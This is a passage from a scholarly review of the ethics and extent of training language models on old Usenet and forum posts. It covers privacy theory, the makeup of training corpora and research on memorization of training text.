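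For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed twenty users of Mastodon and Bluesky, two social networks that no single company fully controls. The interviews covered features such as automatic summaries of a feed, and some participants brought up training on other people's work as a drawback of the technology. One nine-year Mastodon user said that an "equitable way of getting consent and providing compensation" could change some of their opinions. Another found the use of other people's writing troubling, but thought some objections to AI would matter less if people ran models on their own computers. Interviews with twenty volunteers cannot show how common such views are, but their answers suggest that some of the 90% in Loakman and Lin's survey would accept training on certain terms.

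### From today's respondents to the authors of 1998

Nobody seems to have asked Usenet's authors as a group about AI training, and the people in these surveys are poor substitutes. Fiesler and Proferes's respondents were 32 on average in 2016, so a typical one was about fourteen when Ruth posted. More than half of Loakman and Lin's were born between 1981 and 1996. Both groups also grew up with search engines and data scandals, which may have made them either more protective of old posts or more resigned. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes a hypothetical assembly of users and non-users that refuses to let companies train on old uploads because the uploaders could not have foreseen that use, but the example illustrates a procedure and is not a finding about real people.

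People also don't always act on their objections. More than half of the public respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey used chatbots, although nine in ten opposed a common way of making them. A person can use a product and still want its maker to behave better, but this suggests that the objection rarely leads to a boycott. Some people have gone further, including Stack Overflow users who deleted their own answers in protest.

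The surveys and the historical record both show that people are often unaware of reuse. Peter Crone had no idea in 1995 that anyone could look up all his posts, and most of the Twitter users surveyed in 2016 had not heard of research on tweets. Both also show that people are more troubled by the collection of everything they have posted than by the copying of a single message. Crone complained about his DejaNews profile, Reagle's interviewees worried about their Reddit profiles, and the share of Fiesler and Proferes's respondents who were uncomfortable rose from 27% for one tweet to 49% for a full history.

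Much of the surviving mailing-list argument from the 1990s comes from people, such as Timothy May, who thought that posting in public gave up the right to object, but large majorities in the surveys want researchers and companies to ask first. The most likely explanation is that the people arguing on mailing lists were unusually technical. The practitioners in Loakman and Lin's survey are still much more willing than the public to allow use without consent. If the same gap existed in 1998, the mailing-list arguments make Usenet's users look more relaxed about reuse than most of them were.

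The evidence also conflicts over whether people want their posts kept. Usenet users petitioned Deja to protect its archive, and owners of an obsolete computer tried to rescue their forum from Delphi, whereas Reagle's interviewees treated a post as finished once it had served its purpose. The kind of conversation probably explains the difference. The computer owners had built up a decade of shared knowledge, while someone asking strangers about a break-up had good reason to want the thread deleted soon afterwards. Ruth's post combined the two, with a repair tip that later cyclists could use and a remark about her brother that he might have wanted her to delete.

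## Contextual integrity and the argument over public posts

Surveys can show that most people object to something, but not whether they are right. A survey question about "publicly available data" also does not distinguish between the two halves of Ruth's post. Scholars who want to separate acceptable from unacceptable reuse often turn to contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed because older accounts of privacy had trouble with surveillance in public places. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that anyone who gathers information must respect the norms of the setting it comes from, including those about sharing it, even if the information was never secret.

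A norm in this sense is anything people in a setting generally expect of one another, written or unwritten. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, quotes Nissenbaum's claim that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow". His example is a medical appointment, where it is appropriate to discuss one's physical condition but not one's salary.

### How the theory works

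Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence", "for payment" or "as the law requires"). People are identified by their roles, so someone acting as a doctor is a different recipient from the same person acting as a neighbour. A description that omits any of the five parameters is ambiguous, and people will make different assumptions about the missing one.

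Consent is only one possible transmission principle. Taxpayers have to report their earnings whether or not they consent, and Nissenbaum sees no loss of privacy in that. She also does not think that a company can make any flow of information proper just by notifying people and letting them refuse.

The parameters help identify changes that are easy to miss when information is just called "public". Nissenbaum argues that a street camera changes the transmission principle, because people can see who is looking at them in the street but not who is watching through a camera. She is replying to defenders of such cameras, who often point out that any passer-by could see the same people.

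Nissenbaum starts with a presumption against any new practice that breaks a settled norm, because the norm probably represents a compromise between many interests. The analyst then compares the old flow of information with the new one in three respects: who gains and loses, how well each upholds general values such as fairness and freedom, and how well each serves the purposes of the setting. In health care, for example, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms other people's health as well as their own. These purposes can also count against a patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials. Nissenbaum now accepts that an analyst can directly assess a practice with no obvious predecessor on these three grounds.

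### A support forum and a programming list

Denise and Tomasz are two more invented people. In 1999 Denise posts to a web forum for people with multiple sclerosis, which anyone can read without an account. She writes that she has stopped taking her medication because of the side effects, that her employer doesn't know she is ill, and that her sister has similar symptoms but refuses to see a doctor. The same week, Tomasz answers a question on a public mailing list about the programming language Perl. He explains how to process a huge file one line at a time instead of loading it all into memory. His signature gives his name and employer.

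| | Denise's post | Tomasz's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A patient | A programmer |
| Recipient | Other patients, and now and then a worried relative | Subscribers, and anyone who later searches the archive |
| Subject | Denise and her sister | Almost nobody, apart from the signature |
| Type of information | A diagnosis, a decision about treatment, a secret kept from an employer | A programming technique |
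| Transmission principle | Readers may learn from it and reply, but don't take it to people who know her | Anyone may use the technique and pass it on, preferably with credit |

Now an AI company copies both archives and trains a chatbot on them. The sender is now whoever supplied the copy, and the recipient is the company, perhaps followed by the chatbot's users. In Denise's case, the subject and the type of information are unchanged, but her medical details have reached a business that is outside the forum and has accepted none of its conditions. This breaks the norms in the table. Tomasz's answer has a new recipient too, but his list's norms never restricted who could receive it. The theory also covers only personal information, and his answer contains very little. If Tomasz minds that a company profits from his answer without crediting him, his complaint is about credit or money and needs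 a different theory to support it.

The second step is hard to apply to Denise's post. The forum existed so that patients could help one another, and a chatbot that can describe what the side effects are like to live with might help someone newly diagnosed with the same illness. But it doesn't need details about Denise's employer or her sister to do that. Patients who expect companies to collect their posts may also write less frankly, or not at all. Training can't deter anyone from posting to a forum that closed twenty years ago, but members of today's forums can see what happened to the old ones. On balance, the theory counts against using Denise's post as she wrote it, but leaves room for a version that keeps the medical experience and removes details about the people involved. Tomasz's answer passes easily, because training on it helps more programmers with the problem he was trying to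 solve.

Two parts of Ruth's post would have to be tested separately. Her advice about ammonia resembles Tomasz's answer, and her remark about her brother's stay in hospital resembles Denise's post. A filter that keeps or drops whole messages cannot treat the advice and the remark differently.

### The case against "it was already public"

Scrapers, the people and companies that copy web pages in bulk, usually defend themselves by saying that the data were publicly available. Academics make the same argument. Orrù's *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?* cites a study of 132 research articles that analysed posts from social media and blogs. Two thirds did not discuss ethics, and those that justified using the posts mostly did so on the grounds that the posts were public.

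Solove and Hartzog, in *The Great Scrape*, object that "public" has at least three meanings. It can describe how widely people know something or how easily they could find it out. It can be an official label, as when a legislature declares that court files are public records. It can also mean "not private", in which case a scraper who relies on it assumes what they need to prove. Denise's post was hardly public in the first sense, because few people saw it, and no authority gave it the official label.

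Solove and Hartzog argue that people rely on obscurity. People take the rubbish out in their pyjamas because they are unlikely to be seen, and they would behave differently if they knew a camera was recording. People who post online make a similar guess about who will read their posts. Solove and Hartzog think it unreasonable to expect everyone to plan for somebody one day collecting and analysing everything they have ever posted. They also point out that a search engine sends visitors to a website in return, whereas scraping for other purposes benefits only the scraper.

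This argument is stronger against some scrapers than others. Solove and Hartzog classify scraping as surveillance, which they define, following the sociologist David Lyon, as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for purposes such as influencing or managing people. This definition fits Clearview AI, which scraped more than three billion images so that police could identify faces. It fits a language-model developer less well, because the developer is interested in Denise's sentences rather than in Denise herself. Solove and Hartzog would not ban scraping, since search engines, journalists and researchers depend on it. They would require scrapers to have a legitimate basis, encourage scraping that serves the public interest and restrict risky uses.

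In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) address language models directly and reach a stricter conclusion. They argue that "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended". People sometimes publish text by accident, or publish text that concerns someone else, such as leaked emails or a home address posted to harass someone. People also edit and delete what they post, but a model trained on the earlier version can become an unintended archive of it. A model can also make text findable in new ways. One developer put a name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub so that people could get in touch, and researchers later got a language model to output them.

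Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no number of readers above which information stops being sensitive. They cite the Panama Papers, a huge leak of financial documents that more than 300 journalists discussed for over a year before publishing anything. They also mention people who tell a large support forum things that others would tell only a few friends.

They also don't think developers can solve the problem by cleaning the text. In their example, Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced, Bob asks about custody of the children, and Bob then tells Charlie. A program that deletes all of Alice's messages would leave the secret in Bob's, and one that searches for sensitive words would have to detect that a question about custody reveals a divorce.

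They have a similar objection to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one record can affect the result of training. If two corpora, *D* and *D′*, differ in a single record, then for any set of possible models *S*, the probability that training on *D* produces a model in *S* is at most *e*^ε times the probability that training on *D′* does. When ε is small, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without that record.

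Differential privacy protects individual records, but it is hard to decide what counts as one. If a record is everything Denise wrote, the guarantee doesn't cover replies that quote her. For a group of *k* people who all mention the same fact, the bound weakens from ε to *k*ε. With ε = 1, one person's data can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 2.7, but ten people's data can change it by a factor of up to about 22,000, which is practically no protection. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that real leakage is usually well below the bound, but a developer who relies on the mathematics to promise people privacy is promising too much.

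Brown and colleagues propose training only on text that its writers explicitly intended for the public, though they admit that it is hard to tell which text qualifies. Applied literally, their rule would remove nearly every discussion archive, including Tomasz's answer, because people rarely state such an intention when they post. Their argument shows that some public posts were never meant for general use, but it doesn't justify treating every post like Denise's.

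### The case for using public posts

Defenders of training can accept Nissenbaum's theory and still argue that Usenet's norms permitted it. Usenet worked by copying posts, and by 1996 its guides warned newcomers that the copies could last. On this view, Usenet's transmission principle was roughly "anyone may copy this and pass it on", and AI companies are doing what its users always let strangers do. Nissenbaum sees nothing wrong with sharing as such, so she does not object to open settings.

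This argument seems right for programming newsgroups in the late 1990s, but it is less convincing for posts from 1983, long before those warnings. It also treats Usenet as a single setting. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) calls context "a mercilessly ambiguous term". She was responding to a 2012 White House proposal that companies should respect the context in which consumers provide data. Some companies and officials took context to mean the technical platform, others the industry or the company's business model. Nissenbaum argues that it should mean a social domain, such as health care, education or friendship. By that standard, a newsgroup where people described sexual abuse and a newsgroup about Perl were different contexts, although the same servers carried both.

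A second defence is that training does not pass information to anybody. Nissenbaum defines a flow as something that goes from one party to another, and a model is not obviously a party. Training adjusts the model's weights, and nobody has to read Denise's post. The Twitter users whom Fiesler and Proferes surveyed seem to have distinguished between human and machine readers, as few of them minded if only a program read their tweets.

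But by the time training starts, a company has already received the post, and Nissenbaum counts corporations among the possible recipients. Its employees can search the corpus. The chatbot's users also become recipients if the model repeats personal details, as models sometimes do. The defence therefore works only for a company that obtained the post properly and whose model never reveals anything about Denise. In that case there may be no improper flow, although Denise could still object to how the company uses her words.

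This may be a gap in the theory, because none of the five parameters covers how information is used. Anupam Datta, who has worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version, has urged her to add one that does, and in 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was increasingly persuaded. She was thinking of companies that acquire data by buying the firm that holds it, even when that firm could not have handed it over directly. Forums are also bought and sold, and a new owner may have quite different plans for the posts.

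Orrù discusses the distinction between the data people publish and the information others can extract from that data. People who write that a friend disappointed them do not intend to tell researchers that they might be paranoid. A model that learns from the sentence how people talk about disappointment has extracted nothing about the person who wrote it. But someone who uses a trained model to assess a person's mental health from their old posts does extract such information, and this could wrong the person even if none of those posts were in the training data. Some of people's fears about training are about what others will do with the model afterwards.

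The third defence, which may be the best, is about what contributors wanted. People who answer questions on a mailing list usually write for the other subscribers and whoever finds the archive through a search years later, as well as for the person who asked, and they hope those readers will tell others. Many people now put such questions to a chatbot. If Tomasz wants programmers to stop loading huge files into memory, he should prefer a chatbot that has learned from his answer to one that hasn't. Some list members oppose closing their archives to AI crawlers for this reason. Making an archive subscriber-only would also shut out the people who still search it themselves.

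This argument fits the second step of Nissenbaum's test well because it appeals to the purpose of the setting, but it has limits. One contributor cannot speak for the rest of a list, and someone who wanted to spread a technique may also have wanted thanks, a reputation, or corrections from people who knew better. A chatbot usually passes on the technique without the contributor's name, and sometimes invents a plausible answer instead. If people stop asking questions on the list, it may also stop getting new answers. The argument also covers only the knowledge in a post. Denise presumably wanted other patients to learn from her experience, but she may not have wanted anyone to learn about her sister.

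### Problems with the theory

The table for Denise and Tomasz depends on a judgment about what kind of setting a support forum is. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Diamantis (2025) argues that if courts adopted the theory, such judgments would tend to favour companies. Few other legal scholars share his doubts. Of the recent law articles he found that did more than mention the theory, 85% adopted it without criticism.

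Diamantis's main example is Google's search engine. Supporters of contextual integrity compare it to a public library, which keeps its readers' records confidential. But when Diamantis took his son to get a library card, the clerk asked Diamantis for his driving licence. The same comparison would therefore justify Google in demanding identification from every user. Google would probably reject the comparison and describe its users as consumers of a service, or as an audience for advertisers.

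Lawyers could argue about Denise's forum in the same way. She might compare it to a patients' meeting in a church hall, where people keep what they hear to themselves. A developer might compare it to the letters page of a magazine, which any library can store. Each comparison is partly right, because members talked as if they were at a meeting but posted on pages anyone could open. The second step gives the lawyers more to argue about, since it brings in freedom, efficiency, democracy and other values without ranking them. Diamantis expects the side with more money to win most of these arguments. This is a prediction about how judges would behave, and he allows that the theory may still be the best one available.

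Diamantis also worries about gradual change. A company can slightly alter a practice that a judge wrongly forbids and try again, but people get used to one that a judge wrongly permits, and it becomes the norm for assessing the next practice. Discussion archives have already undergone a similar change, though judges played no part in it. DejaNews's author profiles upset people in 1995, but searching old posts later became ordinary. A developer can now compare training with a search engine, which most people accept, instead of with a server that deleted everything within weeks. The obvious remedy is to judge the use of a post by the norms that applied when its author wrote it, since the author relied on those. This would protect people who posted in 1983 better than people who posted in 1998, which seems fair given what each group had heard about archives.

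Other critics think the theory gives existing norms too much weight. Orrù reports the objections that it derives what people ought to do from what they already do, resists changes for the better, and assumes people agree on the norms. She would let people change norms through democratic processes, including where they want more protection than custom gives them. Nissenbaum concedes that settled norms may only reflect what powerful people wanted, but hopes the second step will expose "the tyranny of convention". Usenet is a good test of this because beginners in support groups had little influence on the norms that others now cite against them.

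Research on language models often uses only half of the theory. Diamantis cites a survey, co-written by Nissenbaum, of computer science papers that draw on contextual integrity. None of those papers based its technical work on the theory's normative part. Brown and colleagues leave the same gap. They list the five parameters, treat information leaving an acceptable context as a violation, and move almost directly to their recommendation. They never weigh what patients or programmers might gain from a model trained on the posts, as the second step requires. Their recommendation could still be right, but they don't give the argument it needs.

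*The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarises the papers from an annual symposium on contextual integrity. In one of them, Armen Khatchatourov argues that computer scientists treat context as a set of measurable features for software to detect, whereas for Nissenbaum it is a part of social life whose members work out the norms between them. A program could correctly label Denise's page "health forum" without detecting what its members expected of one another. The symposium's session on generative AI covered the privacy norms that models have absorbed and the expectations of people who use them, but not the expectations of people who wrote the training text.

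Diamantis suggests fixing this by deciding in advance whether the sender's, the recipient's or the subject's view of the setting counts. For old posts, the author seems the natural choice, which would favor Denise's description of her forum over the developer's. But the author is not always the subject. Ruth might be happy for a chatbot to repeat everything she wrote in 1998, while her brother might not want it to repeat what she wrote about him.

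## How much old discussion is in training corpora

How much these arguments matter depends partly on how many posts like Denise's and Ruth's are in training data. Some are easy to count because they come from discussion datasets whose compilers published the totals. Many more are mixed in with ordinary web pages, and researchers can only estimate their share. The companies behind the best-known chatbots publish very little about their data.

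### From HAL to the Pile

Linguists and psychologists were collecting Usenet posts long before chatbots were trained on them. Rinaldi and colleagues mention a German project that compiled newsgroup posts in 1992 and 1993 to study how people wrote in them. The HAL corpus came from a project that gathered 131 million words in 1995. The psychologists behind it built a model of meaning by recording which words tended to appear near each other, and they valued Usenet because it was conversational and covered many topics. Researchers later extended HAL to 320 million words and used it to make a large database of proper names. The University of Alberta's corpus, from Chris Westbury's laboratory, has more than fifty times as many words as the original HAL.

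The Pile was built to train large language models. Stack Exchange made up 5.1% of the mixture, the Ubuntu chat logs 0.9% and Hacker News 0.6%. Another 0.1% was emails by employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

Gao and colleagues checked each of the Pile's 22 components for whether the text was freely and easily available online, whether its use complied with terms of service, and whether its authors had consented. They counted unclear consent as missing.

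The Enron emails, which were private messages between colleagues, received the same marks as the public comments on Hacker News. Both failed only on authorial consent. The American government had collected the emails in a criminal investigation without giving the people who wrote them any say. The scheme doesn't test whether an author was writing for the public, which Brown and colleagues thought was what mattered.

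Components that met the compilers' standard for authorial consent made up about 46% of the mixture. The largest component, a filtered set of Common Crawl pages, did not meet that standard, so any forum threads in it lacked consent as the compilers defined it.

### Dolma's Reddit posts and what came after

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, later built a much larger corpus with much more conversation. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes three trillion tokens of English text, including about 377 million Reddit posts and comments from December 2005 to March 2023, taken from Pushshift, a service that had been copying Reddit. The paper gives the size of the Reddit part as 89 billion tokens in one place and 80 billion in another, both a little under 3% of the corpus. The researchers did not contact the people who wrote the text or collect their consent,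 but they offered a form for requesting removal.

The filters removed much of Reddit. They dropped comments shorter than 500 characters or with fewer than three net votes, everything from some 26,000 banned or sexually explicit forums, and anything its author had marked as unsuitable for minors. This removed most short jokes and one-line replies but kept long posts that other users liked. On an advice forum, those are probably the detailed personal stories.

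They also discarded posts that their authors had deleted. This could matter a great deal, since Reagle found that authors on three advice forums had deleted around half of their posts within months. But the rule works only if the copy recorded the deletion, and it cannot cover posts deleted after March 2023.

The institute's later models do not use this Reddit collection in the same way. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect whether a text was in a model's training data, lists the parts of Dolma in OLMo 2's main training mix. These are academic papers, mathematics, code and encyclopedias, but not Reddit. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens that is 76% Common Crawl pages and 14% academic PDFs. Most of the rest is code and mathematics, and Reddit is not listed separately.

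Reddit users still influenced that mix. The developers picked out good web pages with a classifier trained on examples of text they wanted more of, including ELI5, a dataset of answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Pages that resembled those answers were more likely to be included.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) points out that early corpora combined named sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, but that developers now need trillions of tokens and get most of them from web crawls. Some well-known recent corpora consist entirely of Common Crawl pages, with no summary of what those pages are. Such corpora may contain more old discussion than earlier ones did, but it is harder to identify.

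### Forum pages inside Common Crawl

To find out what these corpora contain, Wettig and colleagues had large language models sort a sample of web pages into 24 formats, such as news article, product page and comment section. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate those decisions and ran it over 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. They also checked how two popular quality filters changed the proportions:

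| Text | Forums and comment sections | Question-and-answer forums | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| After basic cleaning | 8.3% | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| After the FineWeb-Edu filter | 4.4% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| After the DCLM filter | 12.4% | 2.6% | 15.0% |

FineWeb-Edu selects pages for educational value, which most forum arguments lack. DCLM selects pages that resemble a set of good examples, mostly chatbot conversations but also some posts from ELI5, which may explain why it favours discussion.

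These are the best figures available, but they are too broad to isolate old forum posts. The models had trouble distinguishing forums from comments under news articles or blog posts, so Wettig and colleagues put both in one category. The small model also made mistakes, agreeing with the large one on about 92% of the pages where the large one was confident, and on only about 80% in the worst category.

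A European project found a similar but somewhat lower share. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) presents a corpus made from Common Crawl and Internet Archive pages, and labels 6.5% of its English part as interactive discussion. Another 23.6% has more than one label and presumably includes some discussion too. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports about 314 billion tokens of discussion in a less thoroughly cleaned version of the same English data.

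Some of the difference between such estimates may come from the software that extracts text from pages. *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of these extractors, scored them between 0.87 and 0.93 out of 1 on articles, but between 0.52 and 0.79 on 113 forum pages. Some extractors discard anything labelled as a comment in the page's code, which on a forum removes the conversation. Later measurements of the corpus then miss those threads too.

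At Wettig and colleagues' range of 5.6% to 15%, the 4.5 trillion Common Crawl tokens in Olmo 3's mix would include about 250 to 680 billion tokens of discussion. This is a rough estimate, because Olmo 3's developers used their own filter and increased the share of science and software pages. Still, a corpus with no forum in its list of sources could easily contain several times as much discussion as Dolma took from Reddit.

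*DataComp-LM* (2024), the project behind the DCLM filter, acknowledges in its documentation that it did not notify the people whose data it collected. It also acknowledges that the text may include medical information or private correspondence that people posted believing the site was private.

It is unclear whether discussion text helps models much. Myntti and colleagues trained a separate small model on each kind of web text and tested them all on the same standard questions. The model trained on discussion did noticeably worse than those trained on instructions, descriptions or opinion pieces, and replacing some of these with discussion in a good mixture lowered the scores. But the tests were multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and general knowledge. They did not measure whether a model had become better at conversation, which is one reason compilers give for wanting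 forums.

None of these measurements includes the posts' dates, so they can't show how much of the discussion is old. The best evidence comes from corpora whose compilers saved the date of every message.

### TestiMole: thirty years of Italian forums

Rinaldi and colleagues' Italian corpus, TestiMole, has 468 million forum posts and 89 million Usenet posts, written between 1996 and 2024. The Usenet posts peak in 2003 and the forum posts in 2008, and most of the text dates from 2003 to 2011. If English forums followed a similar pattern, much of the discussion in Common Crawl is well over ten years old. However, Italian forums that survived until 2024 may not be representative of English ones.

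They collected the posts between February and May 2024. They found forums by searching for words that typically appear in forum addresses, such as "viewtopic" and "showthread". They had no strict criteria for choosing among the results, but preferred large forums and left out those that had fewer than 1,000 messages or contained only spam.

Most forums run on one of a few software packages, which makes them easy to copy systematically with scripts. Each thread's number was in its web address, so a script could go through the threads in order. Within a thread, it looked for links to further pages and for the block of code that surrounded each post. A script for one forum often worked on another with the same software, but administrators had customised many forums, and someone had to adjust the script for those by hand. Rinaldi and colleagues describe this process in detail but mention no step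 for asking administrators for permission or checking whether a site's robots.txt file disallowed scraping.

The largest source is a technology forum, which supplies about 15% of the forum text. The next largest is a forum where women discuss subjects such as pregnancy and menstruation. Politics accounts for about 9%. The corpus therefore contains many posts like Tomasz's and many that are closer to Denise's.

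Rinaldi and colleagues make two different statements about who can have the data. Early in the paper, they write that the files are "currently available" at a public address on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. In their discussion of ethics, they write that the corpus is only for research, and that they plan to give it to researchers case by case after each has filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence. The two statements are compatible if they intended to close the public page later, but the form can't bind anyone who downloaded the files before it existed. It is unclear from the paper which statement holds now, and people deciding whether to worry about their posts would want to know.

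### A Usenet archive for sale

The Usenet collection that its compiler licenses for AI training is the largest of these by tokens, with 103.1 billion. It has 408 million posts from 18,347 newsgroups, dated 1980 to 2013, and about 97% of them are in English. Google estimated in 2001 that it had around 700 million Usenet posts, so the collection is far from complete, partly because the compiler left out newsgroups for sharing files and pornography.

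About two thirds of the tokens come from newsgroups whose names begin with alt, soc or talk, which DejaNews had not yet added when people complained in 1995. About 13% come from the computing and science newsgroups, where posters had the least to regret.

The collection is small compared with what a large model learns from. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, it would be

103.1 billion ÷ 15,000 billion ≈ 0.7%.

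The Usenet collection would make up about 1.7% of a run the size of Olmo 3's. Even a small share can be useful. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's mix, yet few people would call them unimportant. Developers can also repeat text they value, though Olmo 3's developers avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. Four passes over the Usenet collection would bring it to nearly 3% of the larger run.

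The 0.7% figure is a problem for both sides of the argument about consent. If old Usenet posts make up so little of the training data, a developer could probably leave them out without much harm to the model, so it is hard to argue that asking for consent would make training impossible. But payments in proportion to each author's share would be tiny, since the average post in the collection is 253 tokens long, or less than two parts in a hundred billion of a 15-trillion-token run.

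Anyone can download small samples for free and use them for non-commercial experiments. Commercial training on the full collection requires a written agreement with the compiler. The compiler's description mentions neither X-No-Archive nor any way for an author to have posts removed. Each record contains the text, newsgroup, date, subject, author and an identifier, but no other headers, so a customer could honor X-No-Archive only where the author had typed it into the message itself.

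The compiler argues that the original posts were public, and that cleaning and selecting them created something the law protects separately. Ronda Hauben objected to much the same claim when Google put its copyright symbol on Usenet posts. The compiler requires customers to get its permission before redistributing the collection, but does not describe getting permission from the people who wrote the posts.

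### How compilers remove names and addresses

Compilers often write that they have anonymised their data, but what they remove varies a lot. Rinaldi and colleagues describe replacing authors' names with numbers but no other change to the posts, so a reply that begins by thanking someone by name would still contain that name. Each record also includes the forum, the thread's title and the exact time of posting, which are enough to find the original post and its username if the forum is still online.

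Soldaini and colleagues searched the text for email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. A program that took context into account would have been too slow for trillions of tokens, so they used fixed patterns, which are fast but match only text with a predictable form. If a web page had five or fewer matches, they replaced each one with a marker. They removed web pages with more than five and Reddit posts with any. The patterns would probably have caught the telephone number in Ruth's signature, but they could not have detected that her brother was in a psychiatric ward.

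They also trained small models to test whether replacing or removing such details affected performance, and found that it did not. This is unsurprising, since replacement affected only 0.02% of the web pages. Developers can't plausibly say that protecting people makes the model worse, at least for details that a simple pattern can find.

The developers of Olmo 3 went further with academic PDFs. They used language models to find documents that linked sensitive information to a particular person, and then to judge whether that type of document was meant for the public. A conference paper with its authors' names and employers could be kept, but a bank statement would be removed. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs that reached it. The test is close to the one Brown and colleagues proposed, and its use here shows that a developer can apply a version of it to more than a hundred million documents.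 However, the developers' outline of how they cleaned web pages, which include the forum posts, has no such step.

The compiler of the Usenet collection also looked for email addresses that people had spelled out with "at" and "dot" to avoid spam, and dropped posts that seemed to contain credit card, passport or Social Security numbers. Names stayed in the author field, in signatures and in the lines that introduce quotations. Someone whose own posts are missing from the collection can therefore still appear in it by name, next to their words, if another person quoted them.

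The free samples also don't match the compiler's description. According to the description, the author field has only a display name, and a code replaces the identifier that Usenet gave each message. In the samples, many names come with a partly disguised email address that shows the real domain, and the messages keep their original identifiers. Anyone could use an original identifier to find the same message in another archive and read the full address there. The samples may come from an earlier version, but a buyer or an author would have to check the full collection to know.

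### What audits cannot count

The corpora discussed so far are ones their compilers chose to describe. In 2024 Soldaini and colleagues wrote that the developers of GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, three leading commercial models of the time, had disclosed little or nothing about their training data, not even its size. Companies that released their models for download, such as Meta with Llama 2, often withheld their training data too. Presumably these companies use Common Crawl or their own crawls, and forums make up a noticeable part of the resulting text. But outsiders can't tell whether that part is 5% or 15%, or whether a company has also bought a Usenet archive. Some platforms, including Reddit, also license their users' posts directly, and those posts need not pass through any public corpus.

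Private copies are even harder to trace. An audit of public datasets would not show whether an unpublished training corpus includes Kent Landfield's Usenet CDs or the copy of Henry Spencer's tapes that a stranger downloaded in 2001.

Even for open corpora, the published figures give the number of tokens, pages and posts, but not the number of people who wrote them. TestiMole numbers its authors, so they could be counted within that corpus, though someone who used three forums under three names would be counted three times. In Common Crawl, one page may have posts by fifty people, and an extractor that strips out their usernames leaves one document with no sign of how many people wrote it.

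## What models repeat and reveal about authors

A model trained on a post may not be able to repeat any of it. Training on Ruth's message may only make a model slightly better at discussing bicycles. But models store some passages closely enough to reproduce them, and researchers have tried to measure how many and what kind. People can also use a model to work out who wrote an anonymous post, whether or not the post was in its training data.

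### What counts as memorization

Memorization means that a model has stored training text in its weights and can reproduce it. Extraction means getting the model to output that text. The most common test comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They split a passage from the training data into an opening, *p*, of *k* tokens and a continuation, *s*. They then give the model *p* and have it choose the most probable token at every step. If the output is exactly *s*, then *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context. Suppose Ruth's signature read "Phone (evenings):" followed by her number. If a model completed those words with the right digits, her number would be extractable with a few tokens of context.

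This is a verbatim test, which a passage fails if a single comma differs. An approximate or "near-verbatim" test allows a few differences, such as five tokens added, dropped or replaced in a passage of fifty. A probabilistic test measures how likely the continuation is instead of checking one output. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a memorized passage on one attempt and something else on the next. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its *n* tokens, each given everything before it:

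Pr(*s* | *p*) = Pr(*s*₁ | *p*) × Pr(*s*₂ | *p*, *s*₁) × … × Pr(*s*ₙ | *p*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

If a model gives each of a passage's fifty tokens a probability of 0.99, it reproduces the whole passage in about 61% of attempts. At 0.9 per token, it does so in about one attempt in 200.

The tests can disagree about the same passage. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B, an early model from Meta, the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model's most probable output differed slightly from the book, so the passage failed the verbatim test. But the exact wording had a probability of 0.143, or about one in seven, and counting two close variants raised the total to 0.358. They also tested OLMo 2 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, on Wikipedia text. For 1.42%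 of the passages, the model had at least a one in a thousand chance of producing the text word for word. Counting near matches raised that share to 2.57%.

A match between a model's output and a post is weak evidence of memorization if the text was easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2's training data with passages from entries dated after its training ended. When the continuation was ten tokens long, the model correctly completed 7.54% of the training passages, but also about 1.8% of the new ones, which it could not have memorized. With fifty tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. So a model that recommends ammonia for a seized seatpost has not necessarily memorized Ruth's post, since many cyclists have written much the same thing.

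### The first cases, from chat logs to email signatures

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages linked from Reddit, could repeat text from its training data. They generated 600,000 samples and picked out 1,800 that looked memorized, for example because GPT-2 gave them a much higher probability than a smaller model did. With OpenAI's help, they checked these against the training data and confirmed that 604 were memorized.

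Of the 604 samples, 53 were forum posts or wiki entries and 32 included contact details, half of them for private individuals. One sample contained the usernames of six people from a conversation on IRC, an old chat network, that appeared in only one training document. Other samples contained text that had since been removed from the source pages. The reported examples of removed text were dull, such as error messages from a misconfigured server, but a model could also preserve a post that its author had deleted.

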